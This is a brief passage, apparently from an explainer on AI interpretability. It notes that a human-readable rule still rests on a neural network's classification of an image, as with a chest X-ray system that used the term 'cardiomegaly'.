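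A rule like this would use familiar words, and people could follow its logic. But whether *closed* is true of a particular car would still depend on how a neural network classified the picture, as "cardiomegaly" did in the system that explained chest X-rays.
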